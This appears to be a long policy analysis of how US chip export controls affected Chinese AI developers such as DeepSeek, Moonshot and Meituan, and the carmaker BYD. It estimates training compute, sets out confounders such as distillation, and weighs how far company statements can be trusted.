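He also blamed chips for the gap in talent, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less. Elsewhere in the meeting, however, he said that exploratory research needs few chips, which agrees with Barnett's findings. He added that DeepSeek was short of high-quality labelled data because Chinese companies had started late, and that more money or chips would not speed this up. Even on his own account, then, chips are the largest cause of the lag but not the only one. (He was also speaking to people whose money he wanted to spend on chips.)

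### V4 and the move to Huawei

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, 16 months after V3, with smaller updates in between. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the larger version 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion work on each token, and 33 trillion tokens of training text. A standard approximation, six operations per active parameter per token, gives the computing power for pretraining:

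V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V4: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's main training run therefore grew threefold in 16 months. Leading runs grow fivefold a year, or about 8.5-fold over the same period. The estimate ignores post-training, which has become more important, but the shortfall is what we would expect if the controls had a delayed effect.

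The models' abilities show a much smaller loss. V3 was about half a year behind the best American models. CAISI put V4 eight months behind, while DeepSeek estimated a gap of three to six months in reasoning. Better algorithms or copying may have made up for much of the missing computing power.

At V3's speed, pretraining V4 would have taken about 160 days on the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek already had, so a lack of chips for the final run does not explain why V4 took 16 months. The remaining time presumably went to experiments, data, other models and new software. A chip shortage could have slowed the experiments without showing up in the published figures.

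Reports disagree on what DeepSeek used to train V4. According to Kumar and Sahu, several sources suggest a mix of Nvidia H800s and Huawei Ascend 910Cs. They also call V4 a documented transition to fully Chinese hardware, but that at most describes how the model runs after training. This narrower claim is well supported, since DeepSeek worked with Huawei before the launch and eight Chinese chipmakers had V4 running on the day of release. DeepSeek also tested a method for overlapping communication with computing on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and found that it made ordinary use of the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. V4 drops V3's four-server limit, so the clearest adaptation to slow links lasted for one generation of models.

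There is less evidence of training on Huawei chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a team post-trained the model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs in June. This is progress, but post-training took only 0.2 percent of V3's chip-hours. That same week, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training.

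DeepSeek seems less short of chips for serving users. Liang said that it set a high price for one model because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter. He said further cuts would attract few extra users. V4 should also reduce the number of chips needed, since on very long texts it uses 27 percent of the operations and 10 percent of the stored memory of the previous model, V3.2. DeepSeek has also chosen not to compete for consumers, so a rival with an app to promote might need far more chips.

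On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of its core software for Huawei's chips. By October it had also released V4.1 Flash, a later version of its smaller model. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", and they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter.

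DeepSeek's next model, V5, should be a harder test. DeepSeek plans to train it on Huawei chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the 950 as the main chip. If V5 appears in 2027 and is close to the best American models, it will show that a good laboratory can manage without Nvidia, but not that China can make enough chips for all its other laboratories.

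### What one company can establish

DeepSeek showed that a laboratory can come close to the frontier without banned chips. In 2024, it did so with 2,048 H800s and very good engineers. But this one case cannot show the average effect of the controls, because people study DeepSeek for its success, and a start-up that gave up for lack of chips has no model to examine.

DeepSeek is also an unusual company. It had a rich parent company and 10,000 A100s before the first rule. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with Liang, describes it as the only one of seven major Chinese model start-ups that focused on research and had no consumer products. The controls probably hurt sooner and more severely any company that had less money, fewer chips in stock or many users to serve.

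## Separate the chips from copying and other causes: Kimi K3 and the November 2026 tightening

A Chinese company with too few chips can still keep pace if something else makes up for the shortage. Many people took Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, as proof that the controls had failed, while the White House attributed it to copied American models and forbidden chips. Four months later, the United States restricted chip rental, and several Chinese companies warned of delays. But American laboratories had been making their models harder to copy during those months, so the delays have at least two possible causes.

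### Other causes of progress and delay

A confounder is another cause that changes along with the controls and that people can mistake for their effect. Six of them matter for Chinese AI:

| Cause | How it can hide a chip shortage | How it can look like a chip shortage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) | American models' answers replace costly work of the company's own | American laboratories block the copying |
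| Talent | Good engineers get more out of each chip | A team has to rebuild a model that went wrong |
| Funding | Investors pay for chips at any price | A product flops and the company cuts its budget |
| Open research | Published methods save computing power | American laboratories publish less |
| Electricity | Ample power lets a company run many inefficient chips | Data centres wait for a grid connection |
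| State support | Subsidies pay for data centres | Beijing blocks imports of foreign chips |

Moonshot had plenty of money by the time it released K3. Fortune reports that it raised $2 billion, about ten times its yearly revenue, in May 2026 from backers including Alibaba and Tencent. At Allen's prices, the $2 billion would buy 33,000 to 80,000 Nvidia chips. The money probably came too late to pay for much of K3's training, so its effect should appear in the next model.

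Better methods also contributed. Moonshot said that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its predecessor. In the delay formula, at fivefold yearly growth, that gain equals ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5 years, or almost seven months. Moonshot has published some of these methods, so American laboratories can use them too.

Comparing Moonshot with Alibaba gives a rough test of how much talent matters. Alibaba supplied Moonshot with computing power, and K3 then beat Alibaba's own Qwen models on important benchmarks. According to The Next Web, some people at Alibaba were disappointed that a team with similar resources had built a better model. If both companies had about the same number of chips, chips cannot explain much of the difference between their models.

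American policy can also change the gap. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who favours chip exports, lists bans on new data centres as one way to lose the AI race. Such bans could narrow the gap in later years, but they are unlikely to explain K3, because a data centre takes years to plan and build.

The controls helped produce at least one of the six other causes, so it would be a mistake to subtract all six and attribute only the remainder to chips. State support for Chinese chipmakers is partly a response to the controls. If Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is right to blame the talent gap partly on chips, some of that gap is also an effect of the controls.

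### Which chips trained Kimi K3

The reports about K3 involve two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell. Hopper includes the H100, H200 and H800. Blackwell is newer, and the United States does not allow its sale to Chinese firms.

Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Several of its sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the deal, and would not say which chips it had supplied. The location of the cluster is unclear. If the chips were H200s in mainland China, they would be half of the roughly 40,000 that Grunewald thinks have arrived there.

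The Information reported that Moonshot also used Blackwells. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* attributes this to three people familiar with the matter. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the chips belonged to two Chinese firms, which kept them in their own data centres despite both countries' restrictions. Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across several data centres.

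Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, named a different location, Thailand. He wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a Blackwell product, and had used them there, "likely to train its AI models", Chiacu of Reuters reported. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it bought or rented them.

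These accounts can all be true, since a company can use different chips for experiments, the main training run and later refinement. A rough calculation suggests that the Alibaba cluster could have handled the main run alone. Moonshot did not disclose at launch how many of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters work on each token. If the share was 3 percent, as in DeepSeek V4, and K3 trained on 35 trillion tokens, the run took:

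6 × 86 billion × 35 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

At the speed per chip that DeepSeek reached with V3, 20,000 Hopper chips would finish the training run in about 30 days. A run three times as large would take only three months. K3's existence therefore doesn't prove that Moonshot needed Blackwells, though they may have helped a great deal with experiments.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
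| K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters | Moonshot, which released the model for download | Confirmed |
| Alibaba supplied about 20,000 Nvidia chips | Anonymous sources; Alibaba does not deny it | Reported |
| Those chips were H200s | Anonymous sources; Alibaba denies it | Reported and disputed |
| Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwells | Three anonymous sources | Reported |
| Some of the Blackwells were in China | Anonymous sources | Reported |
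| Moonshot acquired GB300 servers and used GB300s in Thailand | Kratsios; one insider confirms some access in Southeast Asia | Alleged |
| Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model | Kratsios | Alleged |

To assess the controls, it matters more where the chips are and who owns them than which model number they carry. Renting Blackwells in Thailand was generally legal in July 2026. Buying them would have broken the rules, and Blackwells inside China would point to smuggling. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security was still investigating when the White House made its accusation. Talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were at an early stage.

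K3 also shows some signs of a chip shortage. Linking scattered servers takes work that a company with one large cluster avoids. Moonshot reportedly serves K3 on H20s and recommends at least 64 of them for running the model. It soon ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list. A company in any country can run out of chips when its product suddenly becomes popular, so the waiting list is weaker evidence than the linked servers.

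### How much of K3 copying could explain

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The answers can include worked solutions and examples of tool use, which would otherwise take a lot of human work or computing power to produce.

Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3, but he published no evidence for this. According to the German broadcaster DW, he also accused the company of building an internal system to copy American models at scale and of switching between access methods to avoid detection.

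In February, Anthropic reported more than 3.4 million exchanges between its Claude models and users linked to Moonshot, and hundreds of fake accounts. By September it had tied more than 23 million exchanges to the company (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. These reports support the general claim that Moonshot copied American models, but they do not show how much any of the data improved K3.

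Anthropic released Fable in June, according to Fortune (2026), at most six and a half weeks before K3 appeared. That gave Moonshot enough time to collect Fable's answers and use them to refine a nearly finished model, but hardly enough to train one of K3's size from the start. Moonshot could have used older Claude models earlier.

The exchanges also contain little data compared with the main training run. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, or 0.13 percent of the main run's 35 trillion. They could still matter, because developers refine their models with small amounts of good data. But copying on this scale could only supplement the main run, for which Moonshot still needed thousands of chips.

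Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena leaderboard, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from the best American ones. K3's lead over Fable in web programming supports his view, since a model that only imitates another will not usually beat it. A mixture of copying and original work still seems the most likely explanation.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and called distillation common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a summary by a research centre at Georgetown University. The second claim has some support, since Thinking Machines, an American company, used the earlier Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its Inkling model. American companies can buy any chip they like and still copy when it saves work, so Chinese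 copying is not simply a result of the controls.

But copying may hide a large part of the controls' effect. Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of computing power. If the factor is three, copying makes up for about eight months (ln 3 ÷ ln 5 years). K3 was four to five months behind on Epoch AI's scale, measured by release dates, so without copying the same chips might have left it a year behind.

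### LongCat-2.0, trained on Chinese chips

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, released a model in 2026 that it says it trained without Nvidia chips. *LongCat-2.0*, the company's description of the model, reports 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are used for each token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of training text. It also says that the whole training run used "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of chips designed for AI, and that the company never had to return to an earlier version of the model after an error.

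According to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*, Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese chips but did not name their maker. Outsiders can test a downloadable model's abilities, but they can't check which chips trained it. The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* warns that the hardware claim rests on the company's own account.

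The claim is at least plausible. The main run would have taken 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly the same as for DeepSeek V4. If the chips were as fast as Huawei's 910C, 50,000 of them would have finished in about ten days at 30 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, or in a month at 10 percent.

Meituan reported that LongCat-2.0 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two programming benchmarks but lost to Anthropic's best models. In the same results, it trailed Gemini and GPT-5.5 on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, in some cases by a wide margin.

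K3 and LongCat-2.0 are not a controlled comparison of Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. The two companies have different engineers, and K3 has 75 percent more parameters. One company may also have copied more than the other. A better test would be for one company to train the same model on both kinds of chip and report the time, cost and failures.

If Meituan's account is true, LongCat-2.0 still disproves the claim that Chinese chips cannot train a large model. Training frontier models on them may well be difficult, though. A researcher at a big Chinese technology company had told The Information that it was difficult or impossible, and that buyers waited several months for the chips. Moonshot took on legal risk and linked scattered Blackwell servers, which suggests that it preferred them to Chinese chips or could not get enough Chinese chips.

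The model also tells us little about how many laboratories China could equip in the same way. If the 50,000 chips were Huawei's, they would equal a sixth to a quarter of the 200,000 to 300,000 that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could finish in 2025. Many of them may also have contained foreign memory and processors made by TSMC, which would make the model weak evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency.

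### Before and after 19 November 2026

The rule on renting gives assessors a clear date and companies with different exposure to it. Four companies have described its effects or their delays:

| Company | What it expects | Another possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | The next version of its Hunyuan model will take longer to train | It was short of chips before the rule |
| Alibaba | Cloud revenue will grow 30 to 45 percent, after 53 percent in the last quarter | Growth usually slows as a business gets larger |
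| Moonshot | 12 months or more between major releases instead of six, if it loses all computing power abroad | Safeguards against distillation |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip to early 2027 or later | Safeguards against distillation, and a much larger model |

The Tencent and Alibaba statements come from calls with investors. In *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, Ganglani (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Lau expected no such problem with inference, and a colleague said Tencent could run it on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. This contrast is useful because training and inference at Tencent share the same managers, budget and engineers. A shortage of the best training chips should produce such a contrast, but so would safeguards against copying, which also affect training and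 not inference.

Tencent was already short of computing power before the November rule, so the rule can at most have made the shortage worse. According to ifeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026), the company had released a major version of Hunyuan every two months on average in 2026. Yet in August, three months before the rule, a senior executive, Tang Daosheng, wrote that a severe company-wide shortage of computing power had slowed training and products. 每经网's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026) reports that he also said Tencent had rebuilt the model several times. Tencent also cut spending on its Yuanbao chatbot because the app had disappointed, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026), so slower growth there would not be evidence of a chip shortage. Lack of money probably didn't slow training, since the company's capital spending was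 more than six times as high as a year earlier.

Alibaba's growth forecast can be used to estimate its expected loss of revenue. Its AI and cloud revenue was 61 billion yuan in the third quarter. Another year of 53 percent growth would raise that to 93 billion, while the forecast growth of 30 to 45 percent would raise it to 79 to 88 billion, which is 5 to 15 percent less. The rule probably accounts for only part of this difference, because growth might have slowed anyway. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期* (2026) reports that Alibaba may also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, and that it expects its own chip unit, T-Head, to supply most of its new AI computing power after 2027.

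The first visible losses should come from chips that Chinese companies can no longer start renting. Kok and colleagues cite a projection by the Institute for Progress that computing power rented abroad would have grown from about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Most existing contracts have until February, but bankers have already paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. These decisions are stronger evidence than a forecast because the lenders and suppliers are giving up business.

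### Separating the rule from the safeguards

Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November, so it should have been nearly finished before the 19th, but it was still in training on the 26th. The rule therefore cannot have caused most of the delay up to that point. One of the people who spoke to Reuters partly blamed safeguards against distillation. The model is also large, with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that week.

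The delay formula shows how easily the two causes get mixed up. Suppose that a company has a tenth of its American rival's computing power, and that copying saves it two-thirds of the computing power it would otherwise need. Then it loses the ability to copy, and after that half its chips:

| | Effective shortage | Delay at fivefold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 | 9 months |
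| Copying stops | 10 | 17 months |
| Half the chips go too | 20 | 22 months |

The safeguards add eight months and the lost chips add five. Someone who knows only about the chip rule and compares only the first and last rows will attribute all 13 months to the rule.

Comparing companies can further separate the effect of the safeguards from that of lost rentals. Moonshot trains its models on computing power rented abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Both have reportedly been hurt by the safeguards. If the safeguards are the main cause of delay, the two companies should be delayed by about the same amount. If lost rentals matter more, Moonshot should be delayed longer, and Meituan should see little delay if it really trains on Chinese chips.

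Suppose that Moonshot's next model is six months late and Z.ai's is four. If the safeguards hurt both equally and Z.ai rents nothing, the rule on renting accounts for the extra two months. But one source thinks the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which suggests that Z.ai also needs some computing power abroad. In that case, the two months would understate the rule's effect on Moonshot.

Companies also adapt, which makes the comparison less clear. Moonshot has reportedly turned to copying Google and Meta models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. It is also trying to rent chips in Europe. The licence requirement applies there too, but only above a certain limit, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 H100s. To replace 20,000 Hopper chips without a licence, Moonshot would need some 27 sites below the limit, and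 they could not operate as a unit.

Chip rental prices are evidence that does not depend on anyone's testimony. If Chinese customers leave data centres abroad, prices there should fall while prices inside China rise. The Business Times reports that an hour on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, a fall of 7 percent. Asian data centres were also looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The fall may have other causes, but it is stronger evidence that Chinese customers are leaving if prices inside China have risen.

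### How far to trust the companies

A statement is useful evidence if the speaker would be much less likely to make it if it were false. In terms of odds:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that T-Head's chips can already support the training of very large models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so he had a reason to praise them either way. If the chance of his saying so was 95 percent if true and 80 percent if false, even odds rise only to 1.2 to 1. (The percentages here are illustrations.)

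Lau's admission of slower training deserves more weight, because it could hurt Tencent's share price and a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But it also gave him an excuse for a model that critics already considered late. If there was an 80 percent chance he would say this if the controls had slowed training, and a 30 percent chance if they had not, his admission raises even odds that they had to 2.7 to 1. Tang made a similar complaint in August, before the November tightening, so the excuse is less likely to be the whole explanation. Lau's prediction that the controls will speed up China's chip industry is weaker evidence, because Tencent would benefit if Washington believed it and relaxed the rules.

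Alibaba was more cautious about its models. Wu said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Qwen, and ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) also reports that the company was still assessing the effects. Investors care more about cloud revenue, and Wu gave a range for it that they can hold him to.

Anonymous sources may know more than executives will admit, but readers cannot judge their motives. The person who said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot was in effect admitting that the company had copied American models. That admission would be awkward for an insider to invent, and it contradicts the Chinese government's denial. Several outlets reported the delays at Moonshot and Z.ai, but their articles rely on the same Reuters report and its few sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

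Chip sellers profit from weaker controls. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was among the loudest supporters of sales to China, and he would have reason to argue that the controls backfire whether or not they do. Chinese chipmakers have a similar interest in describing their products as good enough. Orders, delivery times and repeat purchases are better evidence than either side's claims.

American laboratories can see who uses their models, so Anthropic's counts of suspicious exchanges deserve some weight. But the company has an interest in how people interpret them. Fudan University in Shanghai points out that Anthropic's announcement about distillation also defended the chip controls. K3 also competes with Anthropic's products, and costs $15 per million output tokens against $50 for Fable. Anthropic's figures for accounts and exchanges are therefore more reliable than its conclusions about what the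 copying achieved.

### Predictions to check in 2027

The companies' statements give dates and amounts that can prove wrong:

| What to check | Fits a large effect of the rule | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K4 | Appears in mid-2027 or later | Appears by spring, with a clear gain over K3 |
| GLM-5.5 | Slips well past March, though Z.ai can still copy | Appears by March at the planned size |
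| Hunyuan | Major versions come much less often than every two months | The pace of early 2026 continues |
| Alibaba's cloud revenue | Grows 30 to 45 percent or less, with customers waiting for chips | Grows by more than 50 percent |
| Chip rental prices | Rise in China relative to prices abroad | Move together |
| Companies with little rented computing power | Fall behind less than Moonshot | Fall behind just as much |

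The first row applies only if Washington refuses most licences, because Moonshot's forecast assumes it loses all its computing power abroad. A K4 release in January would also be weak evidence against the rule, because Moonshot could have trained most of the model before existing contracts ran out.

A lab can easily meet a release date by releasing a smaller model. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the month when GLM-5.5 was due, and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. In December, GLM-5.4 scored five points below the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index. A check in 2027 should therefore record each model's size and its scores on private tests, as well as its release date.

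## BYD: check whether a product depends on controlled chips

A company's success is evidence about the effect of the chip controls only if the company needs what they restrict. People who think the controls failed often cite BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, because its sales abroad grew during the years of the controls. It sold just over 50,000 vehicles abroad in 2022 and 1.68 million in the first eleven months of 2026.

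### The exposure test

Exposure is how far a firm or product depends on controlled items. Estimating it takes three steps:

1. List the product's main inputs, including services such as rented computing power.
2. Mark the inputs that the controls restrict.
3. Estimate how much worse the product would be, or how many fewer the firm could make, without them.

DeepSeek's V3 is highly exposed to the chip controls, since the rules determined which chips the company could buy to train it. Electric kettles are not exposed at all, so a doubling of Chinese kettle exports would not show that the controls had failed or that the United States needed stricter ones.

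It is easy to mistake a foreign input for a restricted one. *中国车企芯片定义权争夺战* (2026), a history of the industry in the Chinese business newspaper *21st Century Business Herald*, cites a study that found Chinese suppliers provided only about 15 percent of the chips in Chinese-brand cars in 2024. Foreign companies such as Germany's Infineon supplied most of the rest, and almost all of those chips were legal to sell, so Chinese carmakers depend heavily on foreign chips but only slightly on controlled ones.

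### What goes into a BYD car

BYD's total sales hardly changed in 2026. From January to November, the company reported making 4.13 million vehicles and selling 4.12 million, 1.4 percent fewer than it sold a year earlier (凤凰网, *比亚迪11月新能源汽车销量50.02万辆*, 2026). Sales abroad rose by 83 percent (周, *比亚迪重回月销50万辆！海外大涨、纯电领跑*, 2026), so sales in China must have fallen by about a quarter, from 3.27 million to 2.44 million. These changes are not evidence that BYD was short of chips or that the controls failed. Yicai Global's *BYD, SAIC, Other Chinese Carmakers Post Historic or Annual High Sales* (2026) describes weak demand across the Chinese market, and 周 also mentions many new rivals in plug-in hybrids.

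BYD made batteries before it bought a carmaker in 2003. It wanted to buy car parts from outside suppliers, but they served their established customers first, and BYD knew too little about cars to tell them exactly what it needed. So it began making core parts itself, including power chips.

A power chip called an IGBT converts direct current from a car's battery into the alternating current its motor needs by switching the current on and off thousands of times a second. The chip has to withstand high voltage and heat, and engineers improve it mainly through better materials, structure and packaging. Finer circuit patterns, which require the machines that the US restricts, matter much less.

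BYD set up an IGBT team in 2005 and bought a loss-making chip factory in Ningbo in 2008. The factory had never made IGBTs, so BYD had to replace equipment and develop the process itself. It produced its first IGBT chip at the end of 2009. BYD's own car business then gave it a customer willing to try an unproven product, which most new chipmakers lack. In 2019 Infineon held about 60 percent of the Chinese market for car IGBTs. In the first five months of 2026 BYD supplied 19.7 percent of the power modules in new electric and hybrid passenger cars in China, more than any other company.

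BYD says it has developed 567 kinds of car chip and that 46 car brands use them (李, 2026, *自研芯片璇玑A3计划2027年首搭腾势量产新车？*). An unnamed expert interviewed in 安静文艺范儿's *璇玑A3，加速国内车企“去英伟达”进程* (2026) says BYD's chip factories use 55 to 28-nanometre processes, which are mature and well above the 16/14-nanometre threshold in the US rules. BYD has not confirmed that range, but it fits the kinds of chip the company makes.

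Scale, labour costs and state support also affect the price of a BYD car. None of them requires a controlled chip, so how much each contributes matters little when assessing the export controls.

| Input | Main suppliers | Do the controls restrict it? | Loss to BYD without the controlled items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batteries and other core parts | BYD | No | None |
| Power chips | BYD | No | None |
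| Control, sensor and ordinary memory chips | BYD and outside suppliers | Mostly not | Little |
| Driver-assistance computers | Nvidia, Horizon Robotics, now also BYD | Older ones no, some newer ones perhaps | Better assistance in some models |
| Chips that train the driving software | Data-centre chipmakers | Yes, the advanced ones | Slower improvement of the software |

The items in the first three rows are enough to build an electric car that people want to buy, so BYD's sales and exports are not evidence that the controls are working or failing.

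### The computer in the car

A driver-assistance system uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to work out what is around the car, then steers or brakes. This is inference, and it has to happen in the car within a fraction of a second. BYD calls its system God's Eye. Nvidia and Horizon Robotics, a Chinese chip designer, have supplied the system's computers, according to a report carried by Huxiu.

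Nvidia's widely used car chip, Orin, performs 254 trillion operations a second. If these are 8-bit operations, as is usual for car chips, the formula in the US rules gives:

TPP = 254 × 8 = 2,032

Carmakers can buy as many Orin chips as they like, because chips not designed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and Orin's is 2,032. A data-centre chip with the same TPP would be subject to the controls if it measured 635 square millimetres or less (2,032 ÷ 3.2). Asia Times reported in late 2023 that the controls had all but closed Nvidia's AI processor business in China, while its car chips were still selling well there, with BYD among the customers.

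Newer car chips are much faster, and the same sum puts some of them over the line:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP, if these are 8-bit operations | Compared with 4,800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Orin | 254 | 2,032 | Below |
| BYD Xuanji A3 | 700 | 5,600 | Above |
| Li Auto Mach M100 | 1,280 | 10,240 | Above |

The speeds of the two Chinese chips come from their makers and may be overstated. Some companies count 4-bit operations, and some assume a shortcut that skips zeros, which the official formula leaves out. Correcting for either would halve the A3's score to 2,800, below the threshold. The M100 would still be above it, at 5,120.

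BYD presented the A3, its first chip for automated driving, in May 2026. Three A3s work together in one car. In September, BYD told investors that volume production had begun but that it had not announced when or in which model it would fit the chip, as 金融界's *比亚迪(002594.SZ)：璇玑A3芯片已开启规模化量产* (2026) reports. The A3 can therefore have contributed very little to BYD's sales of four million cars in 2026.

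Replacing Nvidia's chips with its own A3 may also make BYD more exposed to US controls. The A3 uses a 4-nanometre process, and BYD's own factories appear to stop at 28. Huang (2026) writes in *China’s in-house auto chip push could reshape costs* that Chinese carmakers still rely on outside factories for their advanced chips. The expert who described BYD's factories names TSMC as the A3's manufacturer, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Since January 2025, when a foreign factory makes such a chip for a Chinese designer, the chip is presumed to belong in the strictest AI category. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the factory can overcome that presumption if, among other things, a trusted packager confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BYD can buy Nvidia's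 Orin freely, but for the A3 it would depend on a foreign factory meeting these US requirements.

So far the rules have not stopped Chinese carmakers from obtaining such chips. Nio and Li Auto sell cars with 5-nanometre chips they designed themselves. The companies may have approval, or their chips may score lower under the official method than advertised.

These projects also don't prove that the controls backfired. *Smart-driving chips* (Liu, 2026) describes an effort to rely less not only on Nvidia but also on Horizon Robotics, which is Chinese. Carmakers also have a commercial reason to design their own chips. Nio's chief executive says the company once spent $300 million in a year on Nvidia's Orin chips, and that its own design saves about 10,000 yuan per car. Fear of losing supplies probably contributes too, since Chinese carmakers remember the 2021 shortage, but nobody has shown how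 much.

### Training the driving software

The more exposed part of BYD's business is training its driver-assistance software. Developers use recordings of real driving to teach the software to recognise things such as cyclists, and this takes data-centre chips of the kind that the United States restricts. Gasgoo's *BYD Says Over 3.33 Million Vehicles Now Equipped with Its Driver Assistance* (2026) reports that BYD's cars produce more than 210 million kilometres of driving data a day. If BYD has too few chips, it can use only a small part of this data.

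The November 2026 rule could affect carmakers too, because its exemption for shopping and social media recommendations does not appear to cover driving software. BYD could buy more software from its Chinese partners Momenta and Huawei, but those companies also need chips to train it.

There is no good evidence yet that a chip shortage has held BYD's software back. 雷科技's *开着秦MAX的辅助驾驶横穿广州城* (2026) describes a smooth drive across the city of Guangzhou in a BYD that costs less than 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. One favourable test drive does not prove much. Tessier (2026), in *BYD et les limites de l’Œil de Dieu*, writes that faults in God's Eye raise doubts about its reliability, but faults can come from sensors, data or hurried engineering as easily as from too little training. A convincing case would need something more specific, such as:

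- BYD or a partner postponing a software release because it could not get computing power
- Chinese systems falling further behind foreign ones on the same roads after late 2023, when legal chips became scarce
- carmakers with large stocks of Nvidia chips improving faster than similar carmakers without them

Even a proven delay would have a limited effect on sales, because many BYD buyers do without driver assistance. BYD sold 176,315 cars with it in June 2026, a little under half of its average monthly sales that year. Driving software may decide more purchases in future, and BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, expects chips to matter as much in the next stage of competition as batteries did in the last. If he is right, BYD's exposure to chip controls will grow, and an assessor should repeat the test every year or two.

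### What happens when carmakers really lack chips

A severe chip shortage hit the car industry in late 2020 and lasted into 2023 for some parts. The pandemic and several natural disasters disrupted supply, and new factories take years to build. The missing chips were mostly cheap, mature ones, but a carmaker cannot deliver a car that is missing a single control chip.

The shortage quickly reduced output. AutoForecast Solutions, a forecasting company, estimates that China made 1.98 million fewer vehicles in 2021 because of it. China made about 26 million that year, so the loss was roughly 7 percent of what it would otherwise have made. Foreign suppliers often served foreign carmakers first, and Chinese carmakers had to buy from middlemen at high prices. SAIC-GM-Wuling, a joint venture that makes small cars, tracked deliveries around the clock, searched through three or four layers of dealers,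 and had staff carry chips by hand. It also replaced 486 kinds of chip with Chinese ones.

Makers of power chips were better off. Miao Wei, a former Chinese industry minister, later said that car chips could not be bought even at double the price, and that BYD had an advantage in IGBTs, a type of power chip, because it made its own.

To test a claim that export controls have hurt a manufacturer, a reader can look for idle production lines, high prices paid to middlemen, and hurried redesigns, all within months of the controls. AI companies have shown some of these signs under the AI chip controls, including the premium paid for smuggled chips and Moonshot's scattered servers. But BYD's production was slightly higher in 2026 than a year earlier.

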